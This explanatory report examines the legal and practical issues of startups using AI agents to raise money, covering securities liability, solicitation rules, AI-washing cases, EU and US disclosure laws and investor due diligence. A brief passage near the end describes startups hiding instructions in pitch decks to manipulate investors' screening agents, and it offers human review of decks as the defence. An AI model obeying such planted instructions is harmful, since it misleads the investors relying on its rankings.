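The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can bring a case more easily than an investor can because it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. For some violations of the Securities Act of 1933, it needs to show only negligence. State law can also help the investor. In California, a buyer can sue the seller of a security over a false statement without proving intent or reliance. To avoid liability, the seller has to prove that it used reasonable care and didn't know the statement was false. A startup that tested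 its agent and kept the results would be in a much better position than one that trusted the vendor's accuracy claims.

### Who may the agent write to?

A startup can break securities law by sending even a truthful email to the wrong people. A company has to register its shares with the SEC before offering them for sale unless an exemption applies, and startups commonly use the exemption in Rule 506.

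Under Rule 506(b), the company can't advertise or use other general solicitation, so it should usually approach only investors it already has a relationship with. It can sell to any number of accredited investors, who meet tests of wealth, income or professional knowledge, and to up to 35 others with enough financial experience. Rule 506(c) allows advertising, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this. SEC staff said in March 2025 that a minimum investment of $200,000 for an individual, plus written assurances from the buyer, can be enough verification if nothing suggests otherwise.

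A founder who emails ten investors they already know fits easily within 506(b). An agent that finds and emails 500 strangers may have engaged in general solicitation, even if it personalized every message. A public dashboard or an open chat page that invites investment raises the same issue. A company can do all of this under 506(c) if it meets the other conditions, so the main risk is that a founder turns on an outreach agent while the lawyers are preparing a 506(b) round. If the company loses its exemption and no other applies, investors may be able to demand their money back with interest, even if everything the agent said was true.

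Cera described both kinds of contact in Polsia's round. He emailed a few investors, and many others wrote to him after he posted on social media about a public dashboard that served as the data room. He told GTMnow that those who invested met him in person and mostly knew his existing investors. He didn't discuss which exemption the round used, and companies may promote a round publicly under 506(c).

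#### Vendors that take a share

Companies that sell fundraising agents may also have to register with the SEC as brokers, a requirement that generally applies to anyone in the business of arranging securities transactions for others. Courts and regulators look at several factors, including whether the business finds investors, takes part in negotiations, and earns a fee that depends on the sale. A vendor whose agent contacts investors in return for 3% of the money raised looks much more like a broker than one that charges $500 a month for software that drafts emails.

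A startup that uses an unregistered broker may be able to cancel its contract with the broker, but investors may also be able to challenge the sale. In 2020, the SEC proposed a registration exemption for "finders" who introduce investors for a fee, but it would have covered only individual people, not software companies.

#### Listed companies

Companies with publicly traded shares have an additional duty under Regulation FD. If someone acting for the company intentionally gives important unpublished information to certain outsiders, such as analysts or shareholders likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company generally has 24 hours from when a senior official learns of it, or until the next day's trading starts on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

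An agent that answers shareholders one at a time could easily trigger this duty. If it tells one fund manager that the quarter is going better than expected, the company may have to tell the whole market. The time limit depends on when an official discovers the disclosure, so a company that reads its logs weekly might publish the information several days after the fund manager began trading on it. A company is safer if its agent can access only information the company has already published.

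### When the AI story is the misstatement

A startup can also mislead investors about how much of the work its AI does, a practice known as AI washing. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a civil case. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help, except in unusual cases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

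The case against Saniger shows that a claim about automation can be a material fact. Investors value a company differently if it needs a worker for every order, because its costs then rise with its sales. But prosecutors allege that Saniger knew the automation rate and hid it, so the case doesn't test what happens when nobody at a company knows what its agent said.

The SEC has acted against less extreme claims too. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, then a listed company, had claimed its voice system eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders, although most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's cooperation and financial condition.

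"Our agent ran the fundraise" is the same kind of claim when the company sells agents. It implies that the product can do difficult work without much help, so investors may pay more for the shares. A company that makes this claim during a round, or to attract investors to the next one, should be able to show which steps people performed. GTMnow introduces its interview with Cera by saying that the AI "ran most of the fundraise itself", while Cera describes replying to some investors and meeting them. A founder would be safer giving investors a description like Cera's, because investors can check it.

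A startup that says its agent answered 80% of investors' questions should keep the logs and its definition of "question" to support the claim. Customers may also rely on the claim, and the Federal Trade Commission polices advertising to them. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 over untested advertising claims.

### Does the law need to change?

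*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* takes the optimistic view that existing law and technical controls are adequate. It recommends that developers use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, rather than treat software as a human agent who responds to penalties. They should also limit what agents can do through the interfaces that connect them to other software, and train models to be loyal to the people they act for. Interface limits work well against an unauthorized payment, which the bank's software can reject, but much less well against a false revenue figure, because email systems deliver messages regardless of what they say.

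Kolt (2026), in the published version of *Governing AI Agents*, is more doubtful, arguing that the usual ways of controlling a human agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. This objection is strongest for fraud. A human employee who inflates revenue can be asked why, and their answer may prove intent. If an AI agent inflates revenue, its explanation is weak evidence of why it did so and no evidence of what the founder wanted.

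Law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, cited in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, propose to solve this problem by holding AI to objective standards such as reasonable care, because it has no intentions to examine. This would let the investor in the example recover by showing that the startup hadn't tested its agent. It would also expose careful founders to more of the lawsuits over honest mistakes that the scienter requirement helps to prevent. California's securities law already strikes a compromise by making the seller prove that it took care.

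#### Who pays if the vendor caused the error?

Suppose the startup's agent got annual recurring revenue wrong because the vendor's software used the list of signed contracts instead of the list of active ones. The investor sues the startup for $343,000, and the startup tries to recover the money from the vendor. The contract between the startup and the vendor may limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees, perhaps $12,000. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to ask for such limits and to make human oversight a condition of the agreement. If the founder promised to review every message and didn't, the startup may be unable to recover even the $12,000.

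The contract doesn't stop the investor from suing the vendor directly, but that would be difficult too. The vendor probably didn't "make" the statement, as *Janus* requires, and probably lacked the intent to defraud that *Lorenzo* requires. Private investors can't sue someone under Rule 10b-5 for merely helping a fraud, although the SEC can. Product liability law mostly concerns injuries and damaged property, and many US courts won't use it to compensate a purely financial loss. The model's developer is even further removed, since it may not know the startup exists.

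Most of the loss would therefore stay with the startup or the investor. If the startup pays, it may have to use the investor's $2 million, and the investor bears 14.3% of the cost as a shareholder. If the startup has already spent the money, the investor may get nothing. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, recommend designing agents so that others can trace what they did and assign liability. Here, a log of the contracts the agent retrieved would show that the vendor's software caused the error, but the startup could recover more than $12,000 only if its contract with the vendor allowed it.

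#### Europe and the United Kingdom

An EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI, for products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an investor's loss from overpaying for shares. The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims over an agent's false statements therefore depend mostly on each country's own law.

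In the United Kingdom, a startup needs to check who the recipients are before an agent sends anything. Only an authorized firm may invite people to invest, unless such a firm has approved the invitation or an exemption applies. Exemptions cover professional investors and some wealthy or experienced individuals, but the company could face criminal liability if its agent guesses who qualifies.

English law is also tougher on a company that can't explain a false figure. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, an investor who bought shares from a company after it misstated a fact can claim damages without proving fraud. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it until the contract was made. In the example, nobody at the startup believed that ARR was $600,000, because no one knew the agent had said so. The lack of human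 review that makes fraud hard to prove in the United States could therefore leave the company without a defense in England.

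## Are outsiders told that an AI is speaking, and can they check what it says?

An investor who knows that a startup sent a message without anyone there reading it can check the figures before relying on them. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required most AI agents to identify themselves as AI to the people they write to, including professional investors. The best-known US state laws on AI disclosure mostly don't cover professional investors. None of these laws requires a company to disclose whether a person read the message first.

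### What the EU requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, postponed much of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, but did not delay this duty, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Within Article 50, the Omnibus changed only the rule on invisible, machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Companies whose systems were on the market before August 2 have until December 2, 2026 to add these marks.

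Article 50(1) applies to the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a company that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider, so Lyzr would be the provider of Agent Sam. If a founder subscribes to another company's outreach agent, the vendor is the provider, although a founder who modifies the software and runs it under the startup's name could become one too. An American company that builds an agent to write to funds in Berlin also has to comply, because people in the EU use the output.

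The rule covers AI systems that hold a two-way exchange directly with a person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* doesn't require the person to start the conversation, so an agent that sends a cold email and answers the reply is covered. A program that sends AI-written emails but can't respond to answers may fall outside the rule. The person can be a professional or someone representing a company, so a partner at a venture fund has the same right as a customer to know that they are dealing with an AI.

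The notice must come by the first interaction. For email, the guidelines suggest an AI label at the top of the message. They also call for an agent to name the person or company it acts for, and to identify itself again if someone asks or seems confused. Calling the software an "assistant" isn't enough, and Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me* (2026) warns that "agent" is also too vague. A human fundraiser could easily sign an email "Sam, fundraising agent" too.

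A provider can skip the notice if the AI's involvement is obvious, but the guidelines limit this to cases with "almost no doubt". Under the guidelines, professionals can be expected to notice more than the general public does, as with a coding chatbot for software developers. A fluent email about a startup's revenue looks like one a founder wrote, so a vendor would have trouble using this exception even if every recipient were an experienced investor.

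A more important exception covers text that a person has "properly reviewed" and sent. A founder who asks a chatbot for a draft, edits it and emails it has no duty under Article 50(1). The possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty, so an agent that sends replies while the founder could be watching still has to identify itself as an AI.

Messages sent through an approval queue fall between these cases. The founder approves each one before the software sends it, but may click "yes" without reading it. A cautious company would label these messages anyway. Otherwise, it might have to prove to a regulator that someone read them properly.

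Companies risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though regulators can take a small company's size into account. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) put off formal adoption until translations were ready. The Commission's page for the guidelines now describes them as adopted and offers translations.

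Another part of Article 50 covers executives' avatars. It requires a company that uses a realistic AI-generated likeness of a person to label it. Klarna's 2025 video would probably meet this requirement today, because the avatar introduced itself as an AI.

### Three American laws

California's bot law took effect in 2019, when the typical target was a spam account on a social network. According to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), the law applies only if the user of the bot intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message. The user must also be trying to bring about a sale of goods or services or influence a vote.

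This law probably doesn't cover an email to an investor, although it doesn't exclude investors. It defines "online" as a public-facing website or application, which fits a chat page or a social network better than a private email. A court might also decide that shares in a startup are neither goods nor services. If the agent's claims are accurate, the startup can also argue that it didn't deceive the investor about the content, even if the investor thought a person was writing.

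The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), a proposed amendment, would have removed the need to prove an intent to mislead. It would have required companies to make their bots disclose that they were bots at first contact and answer truthfully when asked, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

Utah requires much less. Under the Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction has to disclose it only if the person clearly asks. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the state's 2025 changes removed dealings between businesses from the law's scope and that the law excludes sales of securities. This rule therefore doesn't give an investor in Utah the right to an answer when they ask a startup's agent whether it is human. If the agent falsely says it is, the startup could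 still get into trouble under fraud law.

Maine's law, in force since September 2025, bars a business from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe it is human, unless the business gives clear notice (text in FindLaw's *Maine Revised Statutes Title 10. Commerce and Trade § 1500-DD*). This applies even if the consumer doesn't ask. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1,000, according to CompliancePoint's *Maine’s New AI Transparency Law*. A fund manager isn't a consumer in the ordinary sense. An angel who invests personal savings might claim to be one, but that claim would be hard to win.

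| Law | Who has to disclose | When | Does it reach an email to a professional investor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The agent's provider | By the first interaction | Yes, unless a person reviews and sends it or the AI is obvious |
| California's bot law | Someone who uses a bot to deceive people for a sale or a vote | No set time | Probably not |
| Utah's AI law | A business dealing with consumers | When a person clearly asks | No |
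| Maine's chatbot law | A business whose chatbot could pass for human to a consumer | No set time | Almost certainly not |

An American startup that writes only to American funds can therefore often choose not to disclose that an AI agent is writing without breaking any of these laws. If it also writes to European funds, labeling every message as AI-written would be simplest, because sorting investors by location can lead to mistakes.

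### What a label leaves out

"We used AI" can mean that software drafted a text, that software is conducting the conversation, or that nobody at the company has read what the software wrote. Each of these matters to an investor for a different reason.

Suppose an email gives the wrong ARR of $600,000 from the earlier example. An investor who knows only that AI drafted the email may reasonably assume that the founder checked the number before sending it. If the email says that an AI agent is conducting the conversation, the investor can't tell whether anyone checked the number, because some companies approve every message and others approve none. If the email included a sentence such as "No one at the company has read this reply", the investor would know to check the figure before copying it into a memo.

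The EU rule covers the conversation but leaves the other two facts largely hidden. The machine-readable marks it requires may show that AI generated a text, but an investor reading an email won't see them. A company can easily provide the missing information itself, for example by writing "our finance chief approved the figures in this message on May 4". This would help an investor more than an AI label does, but the company would have to make sure the statement was true every time.

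### What companies actually disclose

Most agents don't seem to identify themselves as AI unless someone sets them up to do so. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents in their index do this by default. They relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some of these agents may disclose more than their makers document. The index also stops at the end of 2025, before the EU rule applied.

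Platforms for building agents generally left disclosure to the businesses that use them. This fits poorly with Article 50(1), which requires the provider to design disclosure into the system. A founder who buys such a platform may think the vendor has dealt with disclosure, even though the vendor's terms make the founder responsible for it.

Lyzr was open about Agent Sam being an AI, so investors who came through its announcement knew they were talking to one. Lyzr also advertised Sam on Product Hunt as the "world's first human like fund raising agent". A label matters more when an agent writes like a person, because readers can't tell from the text that it is an AI.

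It is less clear whether investors knew SivaClaw was an AI, because reports differ on whether it wrote to them first. Investors who visited a page about an AI agent had chosen to talk to software, but those who received an unexpected email could have known only if the email said so. The published accounts don't include the wording of SivaClaw's messages.

#### The agent called Elif

Disclosure can also come partway through a conversation. A sender called Elif emailed Julien Danjou of the software company Mergify about a tool that scores proposed code changes so that programmers can ignore the poor ones. Danjou writes in *An AI Agent Emailed Me* that the pitch was relevant and free of sales jargon, so he replied and asked how many customers the product had.

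Elif answered that it had none, because the product had launched only a week earlier. It then wrote, "I'm an AI agent, not a person pretending to be one." It added that its operator, Lee, was an AI researcher in Arizona who had given it a small budget and told it to build something useful.

Danjou kept talking and invited Elif to write again in a few weeks. He found the exchange more useful than most cold emails from people, although he recognized that Elif might have written to 500 others that day and that the honesty might be a sales technique. Rob Pike, by contrast, was furious about an AI's email of thanks, even though it carried a notice. Elif's email concerned Danjou's work and asked for something he could judge, whereas Pike received praise he hadn't wanted from a machine.

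Elif told Danjou that it was an AI and whom it acted for, as the EU guidelines call for, but it told him too late. He had already spent time replying to what he thought was a person. If Elif's first email had been labelled as coming from an AI, he might never have answered it, and a company considering disclosure has to weigh that possibility.

### What disclosure costs

The best-known experiment on disclosure predates current language models. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots told customers what they were before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%.

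Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the chatbot was otherwise the same. Disclosing later in the call reduced the damage. A seller would therefore prefer to disclose late, as in Elif's case, but the EU rule forbids it.

These were highly structured calls to consumers in 2019, so the 80% figure shouldn't be applied to investors in 2026. Many investors now use AI every day, and Luo and colleagues found that disclosure did less harm among customers who had used AI before. An investor also has weeks to look at a company, while a customer on a sales call may hang up.

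Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found smaller but consistent effects in the 13 experiments of *The transparency dilemma*, published in 2025. People trusted a person or organization less after learning that it had used AI. Trust fell by about 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading and by about 18% when a firm told prospective investors that it had used AI in its advertising. Trust still fell when the disclosure explained that a person had reviewed the work. Most of the experiments concerned people who used AI as a tool, so an agent that conducts the whole conversation might lose more trust, or less if investors have come to expect such agents.

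AI users lost more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they admitted it themselves. A founder considering a single email may still decide to say nothing, because the investor will probably never find out. If exposure loses the founder twice as much trust as disclosure, saying nothing loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below half.

That calculation looks worse for an agent that writes to many people. With 130 investors and a 1% chance that each one discovers that an AI is writing, there is a 73% chance that at least one does. Investors talk to each other, so one discovery can affect several relationships. The agent may also reveal itself by answering a difficult question with 300 words in a few seconds, or by saying it is an AI when an investor asks.

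Companies that sell AI agents have less reason to hide them. Labelling its agent as AI helped Lyzr advertise its product, and investors who disliked talking to software were unlikely to fund a company that makes it. A logistics startup gets no such benefit from disclosure and may lose some replies, so Lyzr's openness is weak evidence of what most companies will do.

### Can a company's AI be the source of the facts?

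Jeff Barnes, chief executive of Angel Investors Network, objects to fundraising agents even when they disclose that they are AI. Ellison quotes him as writing that "the entire premise of due diligence is independence". Barnes argues that investors shouldn't get most of their facts from an AI that belongs to the company asking for their money, however good the AI is. An AI system probably wrote Ellison's article, which makes it a weak source for the quotation, but the argument still deserves an answer.

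Founders can reply that investors never had an independent source at this stage. The founder writes the pitch deck, picks which customers' logos appear in it and has a strong interest in the result when answering questions. An agent that repeats the deck is no more biased than the deck. It may even be easier to hold to account, because it leaves a written record, while a founder's claim in a phone call is recorded only in someone's notes.

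This reply is right about early questions. An investor deciding whether to take a second meeting has always relied on the company's own account, and loses little if the agent is wrong. But a founder's answer contains information that an agent's doesn't. When an investor asks, "Has that contract started yet?", a founder who knows it hasn't must admit it or lie. An agent that finds the contract in a list of customers may confidently answer yes, and asking "Are you sure?" won't help much if the list is all it has.

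Barnes's objection is strongest when the agent also drafts the investment memo, as Lyzr's reportedly did. If the agent's reply, the memo and a summary in the data room all take ARR from one mistaken spreadsheet, they will all give the same wrong figure, say $600,000, and the investor may think that three documents confirm it. People also repeat errors when they copy from each other, but a finance chief and a founder who prepare their answers separately will sometimes contradict each other, which warns the investor.

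Whether evidence is independent depends on where it comes from, not on who delivers it. A bank statement is good evidence even if an agent finds it in the data room, provided the investor can confirm that it is genuine. If an agent has already given the investor a revenue figure from a spreadsheet, hearing the founder read it from the same spreadsheet adds very little support for it.

Ellison also claims that no auditor, law firm or other third party verified what SivaClaw told investors. The article gives no source for this, and nobody outside the round could easily know it, because investors' lawyers normally check a company before a large investment and don't publish the results. If the round hadn't closed by then, some of those checks may not have started.

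### What an investor can ask for

An investor needs to verify only the few facts that usually determine the price, such as revenue, growth, the largest customers and who owns the shares. In the example, any of four requests could expose the false ARR of $600,000, but they fail for different reasons.

| Request | What it could reveal | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents, such as bank statements and contracts | Only $40,000 a month is coming in | Customers who pay yearly make monthly income hard to read |
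| The log of the agent's conversation | The agent counted a contract that hadn't started | The log leaves out the documents the agent used |
| Written confirmation from an officer | The finance chief finds the error while checking | The finance chief copies the same wrong spreadsheet |
| A call to the customer | The customer hasn't started paying | The startup offers only its happiest customers |

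The investor should start with source documents, because they make the other checks quicker. The investor should ask for revenue for each of the last 12 months, not just a growth rate, which may describe only one good month.

Investors can save their own conversations with the agent without anyone's permission, but only the company's log can show which documents the agent used. Most founders would rightly refuse to share other investors' conversations, but they could share a list of the answers they have corrected since the funding round began. If 130 investors have asked questions and the list is empty, either the agent was remarkably accurate or nobody checked its answers.

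Nobody at the company may have known what the agent said, so the investor can send the finance chief the ten figures that matter most and ask for a signed reply. This takes the company perhaps an hour, and it can reuse most of the answers for other investors. The signed reply also makes a named person responsible for the figures, which helps if the investor later has to prove that someone knew they were false. For the figures that determine the price, the investor should also ask for an assurance in the purchase agreement.

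Of these checks, only customer calls rely on a source outside the company. The investor should pick the customers from a full list, because a founder asked for references will offer satisfied ones. In the example, asking customers "When did you start paying?" would uncover the mistake.

UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026) suggests that investors ask a company for three things in a 15-minute first call: a live, unscripted demonstration with inputs the investors choose on the spot, the profit margin on its AI revenue, and a list of its three largest business customers with what each does with the product every day. The demonstration can show whether the AI works, but not whether the company's revenue is real.

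### Proving who an agent speaks for

An honest company can use a label to tell outsiders that they are dealing with its AI agent, but a fraudster can copy the label. The fraudster could write to investors as a real startup's AI agent, discuss a real funding round and then send false bank details. An investor used to dealing with a startup's agent might not find the message suspicious.

AI agents can use digital signatures to identify themselves to websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website uses a matching public key to confirm where the request came from. Staufer and colleagues found this in only one of the 30 agents they studied. Six others presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes them harder to tell from people.

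A signature of this kind identifies the software but not the company it acts for, and it can't show whether the agent may share a customer list or agree to a price. The European Commission's guidelines point to digital identity wallets as a possible solution. A wallet can hold electronic certificates that confirm an agent's identity and permissions, and the recipient can check them. The guidelines mention both the EU's existing identity wallets and a proposed version for businesses.

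For a fundraise, such a certificate could state that the agent answers questions for a particular startup until June 30 and can't accept terms. The investor would know that the agent is genuine. If the agent wrote "that sounds reasonable", the startup could show that nobody had reason to treat this as an agreement. The certificate would have to be easy to check, because few investors will inspect one for every email.

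A certificate that proves an agent's identity doesn't guarantee that its statements are accurate. Anthropic's shop agent did belong to the shop when it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Investors should therefore confirm bank details by calling a number they already have, whether or not the agent can prove its identity.

### More pitches, and software to read them

Investors also complain that AI has made pitches too easy to send. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and a fund often can't tell which emails an AI wrote. Venture investors process hundreds of emails a week, according to a Product Hunt post by the founder of Fundraisly, a former investment analyst whose product could add to that number.

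An investor who gets 300 pitches a week and spends two minutes on each needs ten hours to read them. If agents double the number, reading takes 20 hours, and few investors will find the extra time. They can read each pitch less carefully, ignore strangers or let software do the first reading. Ignoring strangers favors founders who already know someone at the fund. Fundraisly's ranking reflects the value of such connections, since its founder considers an investor within two steps of the user's network worth ten times as much as a cold contact.

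A founder who uses an agent to write better emails has an advantage only until other founders do the same. Danjou noticed Elif's message because it was better than the emails he usually receives from people. Once most cold emails are fluent and mention the recipient's recent work, those qualities no longer help an investor choose. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a paying customer who is willing to take a call, should then count for more.

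Some investors already have software for the initial screening of startups. According to a March 2026 press release on EIN Presswire, Lyzr and Accenture built a system that finds startups and evaluates possible investments for corporate venture teams. Accenture led Lyzr's funding round that same month. The release doesn't connect the system to Accenture's decision to invest, but it shows that Lyzr has worked on tools for investors as well as for companies seeking investment.

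#### When two agents talk

A commenter on Fundraisly's launch page proposed that founders' and investors' agents connect directly and do the matching. Much of the technology needed for this exists. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 20 of the 30 agents support a common standard for connecting to outside tools and data, and six support one for communication between agents.

Suppose a fund's agent asks a startup's agent for the startup's annual recurring revenue (ARR) and is wrongly told it is $600,000. The fund's agent enters the figure in a table, ranks the startup against 50 others and writes a summary. A partner at the fund reads "ARR: $600,000" with no sign that the number came from another AI. The founder doesn't know about the conversation. When people from the two sides eventually talk, each may assume that someone on the other side has checked the figure.

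EU disclosure rules cover only part of this exchange. The Commission's guidelines exclude machine-to-machine messages that aren't meant to reach a person. But under the guidelines, an agent should tell the people who instruct it when it relies on another AI system's output, so the summary for the partner should include the source of the $600,000. An investor's agent must also identify itself when it questions a human founder, as a founder's agent must when it writes to an investor.

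The two sides could also try to manipulate each other's software. A startup could hide an instruction in its pitch deck, just as a fund could hide one on its website, and the partner would see only an ordinary deck and a good score. A fund can reduce this risk by having a person read the decks of the companies it shortlists and some of those it rejects, because the partner would not otherwise notice if the agent wrongly rejected a good startup.

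Investors' agents could still improve due diligence. A tired analyst may check only the latest quarter's revenue, while software can compare every answer from a startup's agent with 24 months of bank statements. To catch the error in the example, the fund's agent has to read the statements itself, because the startup's agent would probably repeat the $600,000 figure if asked to confirm it.
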